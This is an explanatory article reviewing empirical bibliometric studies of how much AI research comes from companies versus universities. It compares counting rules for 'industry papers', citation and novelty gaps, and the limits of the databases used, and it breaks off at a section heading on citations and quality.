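# Industry affiliation and agenda-setting in AI research: what the empirical studies show

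## How AI research is produced and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the branch of computer science that builds and studies systems able to learn, reason, perceive or use language. Both universities and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI do this research, but it has shifted heavily towards companies, which now employ most AI researchers in the United States, build almost all notable AI models and co-author a large share of conference papers. Researchers have tried to measure this shift and to find out whether company research differs from university research and whether it changes what everyone else works on. Most of their studies use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors and citations. They usually count industry-affiliated papers, which have at least one author who lists a company as an employer. How much these counts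 can show depends on how AI results are made public and which ones are included in databases.

### Conferences, preprints and company websites

In most sciences, a finding gains standing when a journal accepts it. AI researchers, like other computer scientists, send their best work to conferences, where other researchers review the full paper. The largest include NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (Communications of the ACM, 2011), Joseph Halpern and David Parkes wrote that researchers publish in journals for publicity and for certification, a signal that the work is competent, but that in many parts of computer science a leading conference already provides both. Journals still play a small role in AI. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from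 three journals in its December meeting, compared with the thousands that passed its own review.

Computer scientists favor conferences over journals mainly because conferences publish faster. The Computing Research Association (CRA), a body of North American computing departments and laboratories, gave this reason in a 1999 memo to tenure committees, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. The CRA put the wait at seven months for a conference paper and one to two years for a journal article. It also said that conference papers received four or five reviews each, compared with two or three at journals. The wait is still about seven months at NeurIPS, which took papers for 2026 until May 6 and announced decisions on September 24, for a meeting in December. Lance Fortnow argued in Communications of the ACM in 2009 that relying on conferences pushes the field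 towards short-term work written to deadlines, and that researchers' reputations should again depend on journals.

In 2025 the NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts the 2026 submissions at 30,709, more than three times the number in 2021. It also describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Luck therefore plays a large part in whether a single paper is accepted, but it should mostly average out in a study that counts thousands of papers, provided reviewers do not favour company or university work. Reviewers at these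 conferences do not see the authors' names, though a copy already online can reveal them.

Conference submission rules are also changing, which matters when comparing years. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR caps each author at 20 submissions. Authors who have never published at a major conference may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. ICLR set these limits partly because AI tools now make it easy to generate something that looks like a research paper. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the new-author rule and found that it would block 3.6% of submissions, so any break it causes in yearly counts should be small. The large number of machine-written papers is probably a bigger problem for people who use paper counts to measure research.

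Most AI researchers share their work before peer review by posting it on arXiv, a free preprint server. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv has long been the main channel for circulating papers before review in computer science and several other fields. Its moderators have become stricter, and authors now risk a year's suspension if they leave clear evidence of unchecked AI text, such as citations to papers that do not exist. Under a change set out in *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv also requires review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. A fair amount of writing on AI safety argues for a position, so some of it may now reach arXiv late or never.

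Companies also publish on their own websites, where no outside committee has to approve what they post. Anthropic and OpenAI post research papers, research posts and system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company tested them. Researchers who measure AI research must decide whether to count blog posts. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included the two companies' research posts but left out system cards, product promotions and posts that merely repeated a paper.

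### From papers to numbers

Bibliometric studies can select papers by venue or by institution. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of conference growth, covered all 60,406 long papers from seven AI and language-technology conferences between 2014 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Selecting by institution includes work wherever it appears, whereas a venue-based study misses anything published outside its chosen venues. However, a ​study of selected institutions cannot establish a company's share of the whole field.

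Next the researchers pull records from a database and match each author to an employer. They remove duplicates, since the same work often appears as both a preprint and a conference paper, and decide how to credit a paper whose authors work in several places. Then they sort the papers by topic and count papers and citations.

Every step in measuring AI research involves judgment. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", and added papers scraped from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites, for a total of 9,439. They then searched these for words like "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which kept about half, and had an OpenAI model check the remaining papers, including OpenAI's own. The result was 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They took citation counts from Google Scholar, and finished with 92 abstracts and 43 citation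 counts still missing. These methods aren't careless, but a different word list or model would have produced a different set of papers, and a bar chart of the results doesn't show that.

The choice of database matters at least as much. Scopus, Elsevier's subscription database, indexes journals and proceedings it selects, so it omits most work that exists only as a preprint or web page. Microsoft Academic Graph covered more, and many older studies of AI rely on it, but Microsoft no longer updates it. OpenAlex, a free database, took over much of its content. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) found that OpenAlex still indexes fewer references than Scopus, which lowers its citation counts, and that it has the most room to improve in works other than journal articles. This is a problem for studying AI, where much research is published at conferences.

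Missing affiliations are a worse problem for this subject, because a paper with no recorded affiliation cannot be counted as a company paper. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) cites work that found missing affiliations to be common, especially for earlier years and certain publishers. If the gap affects company and university papers equally, totals will be too low but shares will be about right. If it affects company papers more and shrinks over time, the company share can appear to grow just because the records improved. OpenAlex's funder data are also incomplete, as *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) reports for African research, which is a reason for caution in studies of company funding rather than company employment.

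Even when affiliation records are complete, researchers must decide which units count as part of an institution. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined differences between the two databases for 67 pairs of institutions and journals. Missing affiliations explained many of the papers that only Scopus linked to an institution. Other differences arose from definitions, such as whether a hospital or a shared research centre counts towards a university. Studies of company laboratories involve the same kind of decision, such as whether to merge Google DeepMind with the rest of Google. The comparison also notes that OpenAlex has fixed a fault in searches for affiliations beyond a paper's first 100 authors, which would have affected reports on large models that list hundreds of names.

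The starkest gap is for Anthropic. OpenAlex listed no papers from the company when Strauss and colleagues did their study, which they attributed to papers that appear only on company websites. But Anthropic's staff also post on arXiv, most of which OpenAlex covers, so some of the missing papers were probably in the database without Anthropic's name attached. Either way, a study that searched OpenAlex by institution and did not also check the company's website would have wrongly reported that one of the most active companies in safety research had published nothing.

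### What a citation is worth

Counting papers gives a landmark paper the same weight as a minor one, so most studies also count citations, the number of later papers that list a given paper among their references. Some report the median per paper. Others use the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a group's papers have at least *h* citations each. These measures reflect how much attention papers get and don't show whether their results are correct. Halpern and Parkes listed other well-known problems: citation rates differ between fields, fads raise them, and the count depends on the database.

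Publication rates also differ within computing. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* that a whole doctorate yields two or three papers in some areas, while students in others publish several a year. Citations follow the same pattern. If companies concentrate on a busy area, their papers will be cited more than the average university paper, even if they are no better than university papers in the same area. Citations also depend on the type of outlet. Franceschet (2010) concluded that a few polished journal articles were the best route to citations in computer science, even though the field prefers conferences. That result covers computer science as a whole and predates the deep-learning boom, so I would not rely on it for machine learning today.

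Citations are hard to use for studying influence because they do not show why an author cited a paper. In 2017, Google researchers published the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A researcher who uses a Transformer as a tool in an existing project adds one citation to that paper, the same as a researcher who abandoned an old subject because of it.

### Why universities and companies publish

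University researchers publish to get and keep jobs. Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, describe conferences as the typical premier venue for computer science research, and the department sends its tenure committee the advice by Amato and colleagues to help explain this to people from other fields. ICLR's organisers say one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure and grant money. CRA's 1999 memo asked committees to look beyond the number of publications to a person's effect on the field, relying mainly on letters from informed peers, but publications remain much easier to count.

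A company can sell a product without publishing anything about how it works, and publishing can harm its business. The standard example is the Transformer, which Google published. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* calls it a crucial piece of ChatGPT, which is made by Google's competitor OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues add that companies may have reason to withhold findings that could hurt a product's sales or affect how regulators treat it.

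Companies publish anyway, probably for several reasons. Publishing helps them recruit, because people with doctorates in AI were trained in a system that rewards papers, and an employer that forbids them has less to offer. Staff also press to publish after they arrive, because a published paper stays on their record when they change jobs and internal work mostly does not. This matters more for people who hold university and company posts at the same time, or who come to a company laboratory as students. Publishing also helps a company's reputation. ICLR's organisers note that peer review lends research credibility with people who cannot judge its technical merit, and those people include customers and legislators. Finally, publishing can make a company's software, tests or model designs standard in the field. Outsiders who adopt them improve them at their own expense, and some later join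 the company already knowing how to use them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive matters, since companies seldom explain why they released one result and withheld another. But these motives all favour results that impress job candidates or encourage people to adopt a tool over results that expose a product's faults. A count of company papers measures what companies chose to release, which may be quite different from the research they did.

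### Presence, difference and influence

Arguments about companies in AI research often mix three claims that need different evidence. The claim of presence is that companies account for a large share of papers, researchers or models, which counting can establish. The claim of difference is that company research differs from university research, for example in its topics or in how much of it outsiders can obtain, and establishing this requires a comparison. The claim of influence is the causal claim that working for a company changes what a researcher does, or that companies change what researchers elsewhere choose to study.

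The Brookings article makes all three claims within a few pages. It reports companies' shares of conference papers and top benchmark results, and cites evidence that private-sector researchers concentrate on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. It also says that companies are "increasingly able to set the direction of the field". It supports this with two findings: the loss of AI professors to companies hurts local start-ups, and benchmark performance can affect the path of later research. The second is at least relevant, but neither shows that university researchers changed their subjects because of what companies did.

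Companies can publish a large share of a field's papers, and favor different subjects from universities, without changing what the field studies. Suppose that 100 university researchers each write one paper a year, 45 of them on language models. Companies looking for language-model experts then hire 40 of the researchers, including 30 of those 45, and everyone keeps studying the same subject. The next year, three quarters of the 40 company papers are about language models, compared with one quarter of the 60 university papers, but the total is still 45. Someone who saw only the second year's papers could not tell whether the companies had hired 30 people who already studied language models or persuaded 30 people to switch to the subject.

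## What makes a paper an industry paper

Published estimates of the share of AI papers that come from companies range from under 3% to over 45%. Much of the gap is due to how researchers decide which papers count as company papers, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

### Five ways to count

Most studies use an any-author rule, which counts a paper as an industry paper if at least one author is from a company. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), for example, applied it to five AI conferences. The rule is easy to apply and shows how often companies are involved, but it counts a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer the same as one written entirely at Google.

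An all-company rule counts a paper as industry research only if every author works for a company. It includes research that companies did alone but leaves out joint work, even when a company led the project. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead sorts papers into those by universities alone, by companies alone, and by both.

Fractional counting divides credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their number of authors. If one of four authors works for a company, the paper adds a quarter to the company total. This method comes closest to measuring how much of the work company staff did, but it assumes that all authors contributed equally, so a company researcher who supplied the idea and the computing power gets the same credit as a colleague who checked the references.

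Under a funding rule, a paper is industry-funded if its acknowledgements list a company as a source of money, regardless of who employs the authors. This rule mostly picks up university papers with company grants. It probably misses many papers from company laboratories, because employees have little reason to thank their employer for their salaries.

Finally, some studies look for financial ties over a researcher's whole career. A tie is any past or present payment from a company to a researcher, including salary, grants, fellowships and internships. Someone who interned at Microsoft in the summer of 2005 still has a tie today. These studies usually count people, but they can also count papers with at least one author who has a tie.

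### Ten invented papers

Suppose a small conference accepts these ten papers.

| Paper | Authors | Authors at a company | Thanks a company for money | Any author ever paid by a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | No | Yes |
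| 9 | 3 | 0 | No | No |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

Papers 1 to 4 each have a company author, so the any-author rule gives an industry share of 40%. Paper 1 is the only one with all company authors, so the all-company rule gives 10%. Fractional counting gives 1 + ¼ + ¼ + ½ = 2 papers, or 20%. The funding rule also gives 10%, but the paper it counts is paper 5, which none of the employer-based rules count. Papers 1 to 8 each have an author with a financial tie, so counting financial ties gives 80%.

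The any-author share also depends on how many people write each paper. Suppose that 10% of all authors work for companies and are spread across papers at random. The chance that a paper with *n* authors has at least one company author is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27% for three authors and 47% for six. Doubling team size from three to six would raise the industry share by 20 percentage points even if companies still employed the same share of researchers. The real effect is smaller because colleagues tend to write together, but the any-author rule is still a poor guide to long-term growth in a field where author lists are getting longer, a problem that fractional counting avoids.

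### Why published figures disagree

In a *Science* article introduced by MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one company co-author. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, also count papers with at least one company author and put the share at over 45%. They describe these as AI publications, but their chart covers a broader sample, computer science conference papers in the Scopus database from 2005 to 2023. In the same chart, the share with an author from one of six top firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) is about 5 to 11%.

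A third figure puts the industry share of AI papers at 32% around 2019. It comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched American AI researchers to payroll records and used their highest-paid jobs instead of the affiliations printed on the papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that 11% of papers at ten leading conferences acknowledged company funding in 2020, and 9% in 2022. It treats these figures as lower bounds, since authors sometimes forget or omit their funders. The 38% and the 11% can both be right, even though they describe the same year and similar conferences.

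The share of papers counted as industry papers can differ tenfold depending on the rule used. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) studied 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They identified company affiliations by searching for brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one company author, but only 2.68% had company authors alone. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wrote that other definitions of an industry paper gave them similar results. That may be true of the upward trend, but their 38% figure would probably be much lower if every author had to work for a company.

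The share also depends on which companies a study counts. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the share of papers with at least one company author peaked at 36% in 2022. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, found only 14% for that year, though they used the same measure and took their papers from the same online archive, the ACL Anthology. They searched only for the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list, so they left out smaller firms and may have missed private ones. Their 14% is therefore a figure for Big Tech, the few largest technology companies, and every study draws up its own list of those.

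Researchers also differ in how they classify institutions that are neither companies nor universities. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, took each institution's type from a public registry and compared only those listed as "company" or "education", which left out hospitals, government laboratories and nonprofits. Akcigit and colleagues count every main job outside higher education as industry, including research jobs at hospitals. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) combines a registry with a list of words, such as "university" and "college", that mark an institution as academic.

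Comparing figures from different studies can therefore suggest changes that never happened. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) collected informal counts for ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. In those counts, the industry share was 20–25% in 2017 and 45% in 2018, while another count found 22.2% for ICML and NeurIPS together in 2019. The share is unlikely to have doubled in one year and halved in the next. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports 11.43% for machine learning in 2020–2024, which looks like a steep drop next to 38%. But that figure is for "industry collaboration", which the paper uses to gauge ties between companies and universities, and it may leave out papers that companies wrote alone.

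### Hard cases

Some professors also hold company posts. The faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. If a professor lists both employers, the any-author rule makes the paper an industry paper, and fractional counting can split the professor's share in half. The all-company rule is ambiguous in this case. If the professor lists only the university, none of the three methods counts the company.

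Payroll records can reveal the second job, and Akcigit and colleagues found that such jobs became more common among AI academics after 2017. But they assign each person to whichever employer pays more, and their records miss most consulting fees. Dual affiliation seems to be rare in science as a whole. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of 22 million articles in which fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company. They consider an academic with a company affiliation to have a conflict of interest by definition. But their 27.65% doesn't measure how common dual affiliation is, because it includes every paper with a company author, and many of those authors may have only one employer.

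A student who writes a paper during a company internship might list the company, the university or both. The choice often makes no difference under the any-author rule, because a supervisor at the company is usually an author too. But it changes the fractional count and can decide whether the paper meets the all-company rule. Researchers who look for career ties count the internship as a tie permanently.

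Abdalla and colleagues looked up the CVs and websites of 681 authors from the 2022 ACL conference, the main meeting in language processing. Among those with enough information online, 74% of students had held a company internship or scholarship and 66% of faculty had received company funding. Only 30% of the authors worked for a company. The team picked one author at random from each paper, so the 30% is close to what a fractional count would give. Ties are also hard to identify reliably. When a second person rechecked 20 of the authors, the two results agreed only 71% of the time on whether an author had done an internship.

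Donated computing power raises a different classification problem. If a university team trains a model on free credit from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the resulting paper is purely a university paper by affiliation. Gnewuch and Ruas treat AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as names for their parent companies, so they would count the paper as industry-funded if Scopus listed AWS as a funder. A few hundred dollars of credit would then count as much as a grant that paid for the whole project. A strict reading of "source of money" would exclude the credit, which seems worse when computing power is the main cost of the research.

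OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit company, with a cap on investors' returns, in 2019. Bosten and Kleinberg list it among their company brands, although they otherwise class nonprofits as non-industry. Gnewuch and Ruas call it a nonprofit in one passage and a company in another. The stock-exchange list that Abdalla and colleagues used may omit it. Classifying each paper by OpenAI's legal status at the time would be more accurate, but the industry share would then jump in 2019 even though the same people were doing the same research. For a study of trends, it is probably better to give OpenAI one label throughout and report the results with and without its papers.

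The Vector Institute is also hard to classify because about a third of its budget comes from industry and most of the rest from governments. Studies that go by affiliation would normally class its papers as non-industry. A funding count would probably do the same if the authors acknowledged only the institute and not the companies that fund it. None of the five rules counts a paper as partly industry because of indirect company funding.

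### The Grey Hoodie Project

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue that technology companies' funding of universities resembles the tobacco industry's. As part of that argument, they looked for ties to Big Tech at any point in professors' careers. They studied 267 tenure-track research faculty in the computer science departments of the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Their Big Tech list had 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber and OpenAI.

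They checked each professor's CV and personal website for grants or awards from a listed company, company funding during graduate or postdoctoral training, and any work for a company, including consulting and internships. If a published CV mentioned no tie, they recorded a "no". If they found too little information, they recorded "unknown" and left the person out of the main percentages. They also identified faculty who worked on AI, and those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or the social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

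| Group | Direct grant or award, among those with known answers | Any financial tie, among those with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 faculty | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| 135 who work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| 49 with an AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure is based on only 33 people. Direct funding was just as common among AI faculty in general as among those who wrote on ethics, so the study gives little reason to think companies singled out ethics researchers for grants. It is unknown whether 119 of the 267 faculty had any tie, so the true share could be as low as 47%, if none of the 119 had one, or as high as 91%, if all of them did. Abdalla and Abdalla also caution that the four universities are elite and that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

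In a separate search of *Nature* and *Science*, they found 17 commentary pieces on the ethics or social effects of AI, 10 of which (59%) had at least one author with an industry tie. Gnewuch and Ruas later described this as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", a much broader claim than 17 opinion pieces in two general science journals can support.

The main objection to the study is that it counts any past tie, however small. An internship twenty years ago counts the same as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla, who disclosed a past internship at Google, would have a tie by this standard. The paper argues that repeated, friendly contact with companies makes researchers more likely to adopt the companies' view of ethics without noticing. It says it does not mean to imply that graduate funding will consciously bias a professor ten years later. But if the effect depends on repetition,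 a measure that treats one contact the same as twenty is poorly suited to testing it. The figures for direct grants and awards are more useful because they exclude internships and student fellowships, though they also have no minimum amount or time limit.

Abdalla and Abdalla said missing information was their biggest obstacle and proposed requiring every researcher to post complete funding records online. If those records included dates and amounts, later studies could distinguish a single summer job from a decade of grants.

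## The company share of papers and citations

The best-known figures on companies' growth in AI research come from a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. It measures companies' role in papers, models, test results and hiring, mostly up to 2020 or 2021. Two of the three worked at MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy.

| What Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured | Earlier | Later |
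|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Companies' share of the ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time for which companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model on a benchmark | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |

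The share of papers rose least, partly because companies already had authors on more than a fifth of them in 2000. The benchmark figures come from 20 standard tests that researchers use to compare models in areas from translation to robotics. Any model that a company and a university built together counts as a company model. The 91% therefore means that universities working without companies rarely led after 2020, but universities may have helped to build many of the leading models.

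The figures for the largest models use the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, as a stand-in for computing power and ability. In image classification, company models had on average 29 times as many parameters as university models in 2021. Parameter count was a reasonable stand-in then because larger models took more computing power to train and usually performed better, but it works less well now. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter counts of several of their largest models, so nobody outside the companies could update this series.

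Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also found that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. They compared more than $340 billion of company spending on AI worldwide in 2021 with $1.5 billion from US government agencies outside defence. That comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding, because the first figure covers all company spending on AI and the second excludes US military spending and all other governments.

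In language processing, the rise came later. Abdalla and colleagues searched 78,187 papers for authors at the large technology companies on their list, and found them on 1.5% of papers in 1995, 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. The share changed most at the leading conferences, rising from 5% in 2013–2015 to 20% in 2019–2021 at ACL, and from 3% to about a quarter at EMNLP. Bosten and Kleinberg found fewer company papers than expected at workshops, so a study of top conferences alone will tend to overstate companies' share of the field's papers.

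### Since 2020

The company share of papers at leading conferences seems to have peaked around 2020. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, looked at five conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2014 to 2024. The share of papers with a company author was highest between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar pattern for papers co-written by companies and universities. Their share was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and has declined since.

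Some parts of the field don't fit this pattern. The company share that Bosten and Kleinberg measured for language processing peaked in 2022. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, company collaboration fell sharply in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 but rose rapidly in computer vision. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that the company share at BRACIS, a Brazilian AI conference, rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 7.6% in 2025. Companies were still rare there after they had become common at the leading conferences.

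The best data for 2025 come from arXiv. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used an OpenAI model to sort the authors' institutions for about 127,000 papers in arXiv's AI category. Among the papers they could classify, the share with a company author fell from 38% in 2021 to 35% in 2025. But they could not classify 32% of the papers in 2021 or 37% in 2025. They checked 50 of the unclassified papers from each year by hand and found companies more often in the 2025 sample. If the samples are representative, the company share of all papers was about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025. With only 50 papers checked, the 2025 figure could be off by five points in either direction. The data are therefore consistent with a small fall, a small rise or no change.

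Current figures for the big conferences are harder to find. The website AI World mapped the affiliations on NeurIPS 2025 papers and noted that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a position at a major AI laboratory. It counted each affiliation, so one person with two employers can appear under both academia and industry, which makes the map a poor basis for extending the series by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson.

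Companies have a much smaller share when all AI publications are counted. Stanford HAI credits them with 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68.1% for universities, 12.4% for government institutions and 4.6% for nonprofits. The difference from 38% is not evidence of a decline, because Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language publications in OpenAlex, fewer than a quarter of which came from conferences of any kind. Its sector shares also add up to 100%, so they do not follow the any-author rule. Stanford HAI left out publications with unknown affiliations, which may be a large group, since it could not identify a country for 39% of the 2024 publications. Companies' share was just under a quarter in the United States and 18% in China.

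Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. It attributes 17 of them to industry in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. These counts probably cover only papers that companies wrote without outside co-authors, because Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five. Companies could therefore be involved in many of the most-cited papers.

### Why the share stopped rising

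One possible reason is that universities increased their output faster than companies did. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. NeurIPS (2025) alone now accepts more than four times as many papers as all five published in 2014. Among the arXiv papers that Maganur and Kejriwal could classify, those with a company author roughly tripled between 2021 and 2025, but the company share still fell because papers from universities alone grew three and a half times.

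Coakley and colleagues suggest instead that companies have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products because AI has become so profitable. They say the number of company papers has declined since the peak. But their chart plots a percentage, and a smaller percentage of a much larger total can still mean more papers.

These explanations are compatible. A company that kept its ten most valuable results secret and published 500 routine ones would hardly change a count of papers. Withholding should be easier to see among the most influential papers, and the fall from 19 to six in Stanford HAI's list fits the idea that companies now hold back their best work. The fall could also reflect a shift from papers that companies write alone to papers they write with universities, or a failure by OpenAlex to record authors' employers for work on company websites. The evidence for faster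 growth at universities is more direct, so that growth is probably the main reason for the falling share.

### Citations and online attention

Companies receive a much larger share of citations than of papers. Färber and Tampakis studied AI papers published in journals and at conferences from 2012 onwards. About 72,000 came from universities alone, 3,800 from universities and companies together, and 1,500 from companies alone. The company-only papers averaged 83.6 citations, the joint papers 70, and the university-only papers about 17.

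A few highly cited papers account for much of this gap. In a smaller sample from five major conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median was five for both. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* reports a similar pattern among that conference's older papers. Those with a company author averaged 30 citations and the others 7.5, but the median was four for both.

To limit the effect of a few very highly cited papers, Färber and Tampakis also sorted the papers in their main dataset into six classes by number of citations. A paper in the bottom half scored one point and a paper in the top 1% scored six. A random selection of papers would average 1.91. University papers averaged almost exactly that, company papers 2.34 and joint company-university papers 2.67. Companies therefore have a broad advantage, but it is much smaller than average citation counts suggest.

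The advantage is also fairly new. For papers published in 2012, the three groups had nearly the same average. The gap was widest for papers from 2015, when company papers averaged about 300 citations and university papers 21. Färber and Tampakis also looked at electrical engineering for comparison, and there company papers averaged slightly fewer citations than university papers. So something about AI after 2012 probably gave companies an edge. The most obvious candidate is deep learning, where it helps to have plenty of data and computing power.

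Only a few companies benefit much. Google wrote about one in seven of the company-only papers but received more than half of the citations to them. Together with Microsoft and Facebook, it received almost 80%. Färber and Tampakis recalculated the average without the largest contributors:

| Papers | Average citations | Compared with universities |
|---|---|---|
| University only | 17.2 | – |
| Company only | 83.6 | 4.9 times |
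| Company only, without Google | 41.3 | 2.4 times |
| Company only, without the top three companies | 24.3 | 1.4 times |

The remaining companies still have a median of four citations, compared with three for universities. The comparison is not quite fair, because Färber and Tampakis removed the most successful companies but kept the most successful universities. The University of California, Berkeley, alone had over 53,000 citations, more than any company except Google. The exercise does show that the citation advantage belongs mostly to three firms, so attributing it to "company research" is misleading.

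Even those firms differ greatly from one another. In language processing, Abdalla and colleagues found that a typical Meta paper received 8.0 citations for each year since publication, compared with 4.5 for Google's parent company Alphabet, 3.2 for Stanford and 2.8 for Microsoft. Microsoft nevertheless had the highest h-index of any institution, at 123, helped by three decades of publishing. Meta's papers had 114 citations on average but a median of 20, which again suggests that a few highly cited papers raised the average. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that companies have more one-off successes and that university research is more regular.

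Färber and Tampakis also measured attention outside science, using Altmetric's score, which combines mentions in news articles, blogs, policy documents and social media. Company papers averaged 28.6, joint papers 12.9 and university papers 12.0. The median was 3 for all three groups. This part of the study included only 294 company papers, and one scored 3,051. Without that paper, the company average would be about 18.

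A more robust result is that about 11% of company papers were in the top fifth for both citations and online attention, compared with 6% of university papers. Companies have press offices and well-known brands, so some of the online attention probably reflects publicity rather than the research itself.

### Which papers are more novel

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Lizhen Liang and colleagues used AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 to test whether companies lead on citations while universities try more unusual ideas.

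The study measured novelty through each paper's list of references. Every two references form a pair of venues, such as a machine-learning conference and a radiology journal. The study compared how often papers cited each pair with how often they would if references were combined at random. The resulting z-score is the difference from chance in standard deviations, and a negative score means that the pair is rarer than expected by chance. The study then took the 10th percentile of the scores for each paper's pairs. A paper counts as novel, or "atypical", if this score is low. A paper that cites mostly standard pairs can still qualify if some of its pairs are unusual enough.

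By this measure, university teams were the most novel. Their median novelty in 2020 was 2.8 times that of company teams. University teams still ranked first, followed by joint teams and then company teams, after Liang and colleagues adjusted for subfield, year, team size, and the authors' experience and earlier citations. The difference between universities and companies was less than half the difference between robotics, the most novel subfield, and language processing, the least novel.

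The order for citations was different. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the most-cited tenth. After the same adjustments, joint teams had the most citations, followed by company teams and then university teams. Company teams had roughly 20% more citations than university teams, assuming that Liang and colleagues used natural logarithms. They say at one point that the advantage of joint teams disappears after adjustment, but in their table it only shrinks.

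Joint papers by companies and universities don't seem to combine the strengths of both. The first and last authors usually lead the work. When both were from companies, the papers were highly cited and conventional, and when both were from universities, they were less cited and more novel. This suggests that a paper's citations and novelty depend more on who leads the project than on whether it has a partner from the other sector.

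The study's main weakness is that a paper can have an unusual reference list without having a new idea. One paper applied existing statistical methods and neural networks to chest X-rays, and it scored as highly atypical because it drew on fields that AI researchers seldom cite together. A team that invented a better kind of neural network might cite only machine-learning papers and score as conventional. The measure therefore favours applications in distant fields, which may be more common at universities, over advances within machine learning. The study is decent evidence that universities draw on a wider range of literature, but weaker evidence that they have more original ideas.

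### Citations and quality

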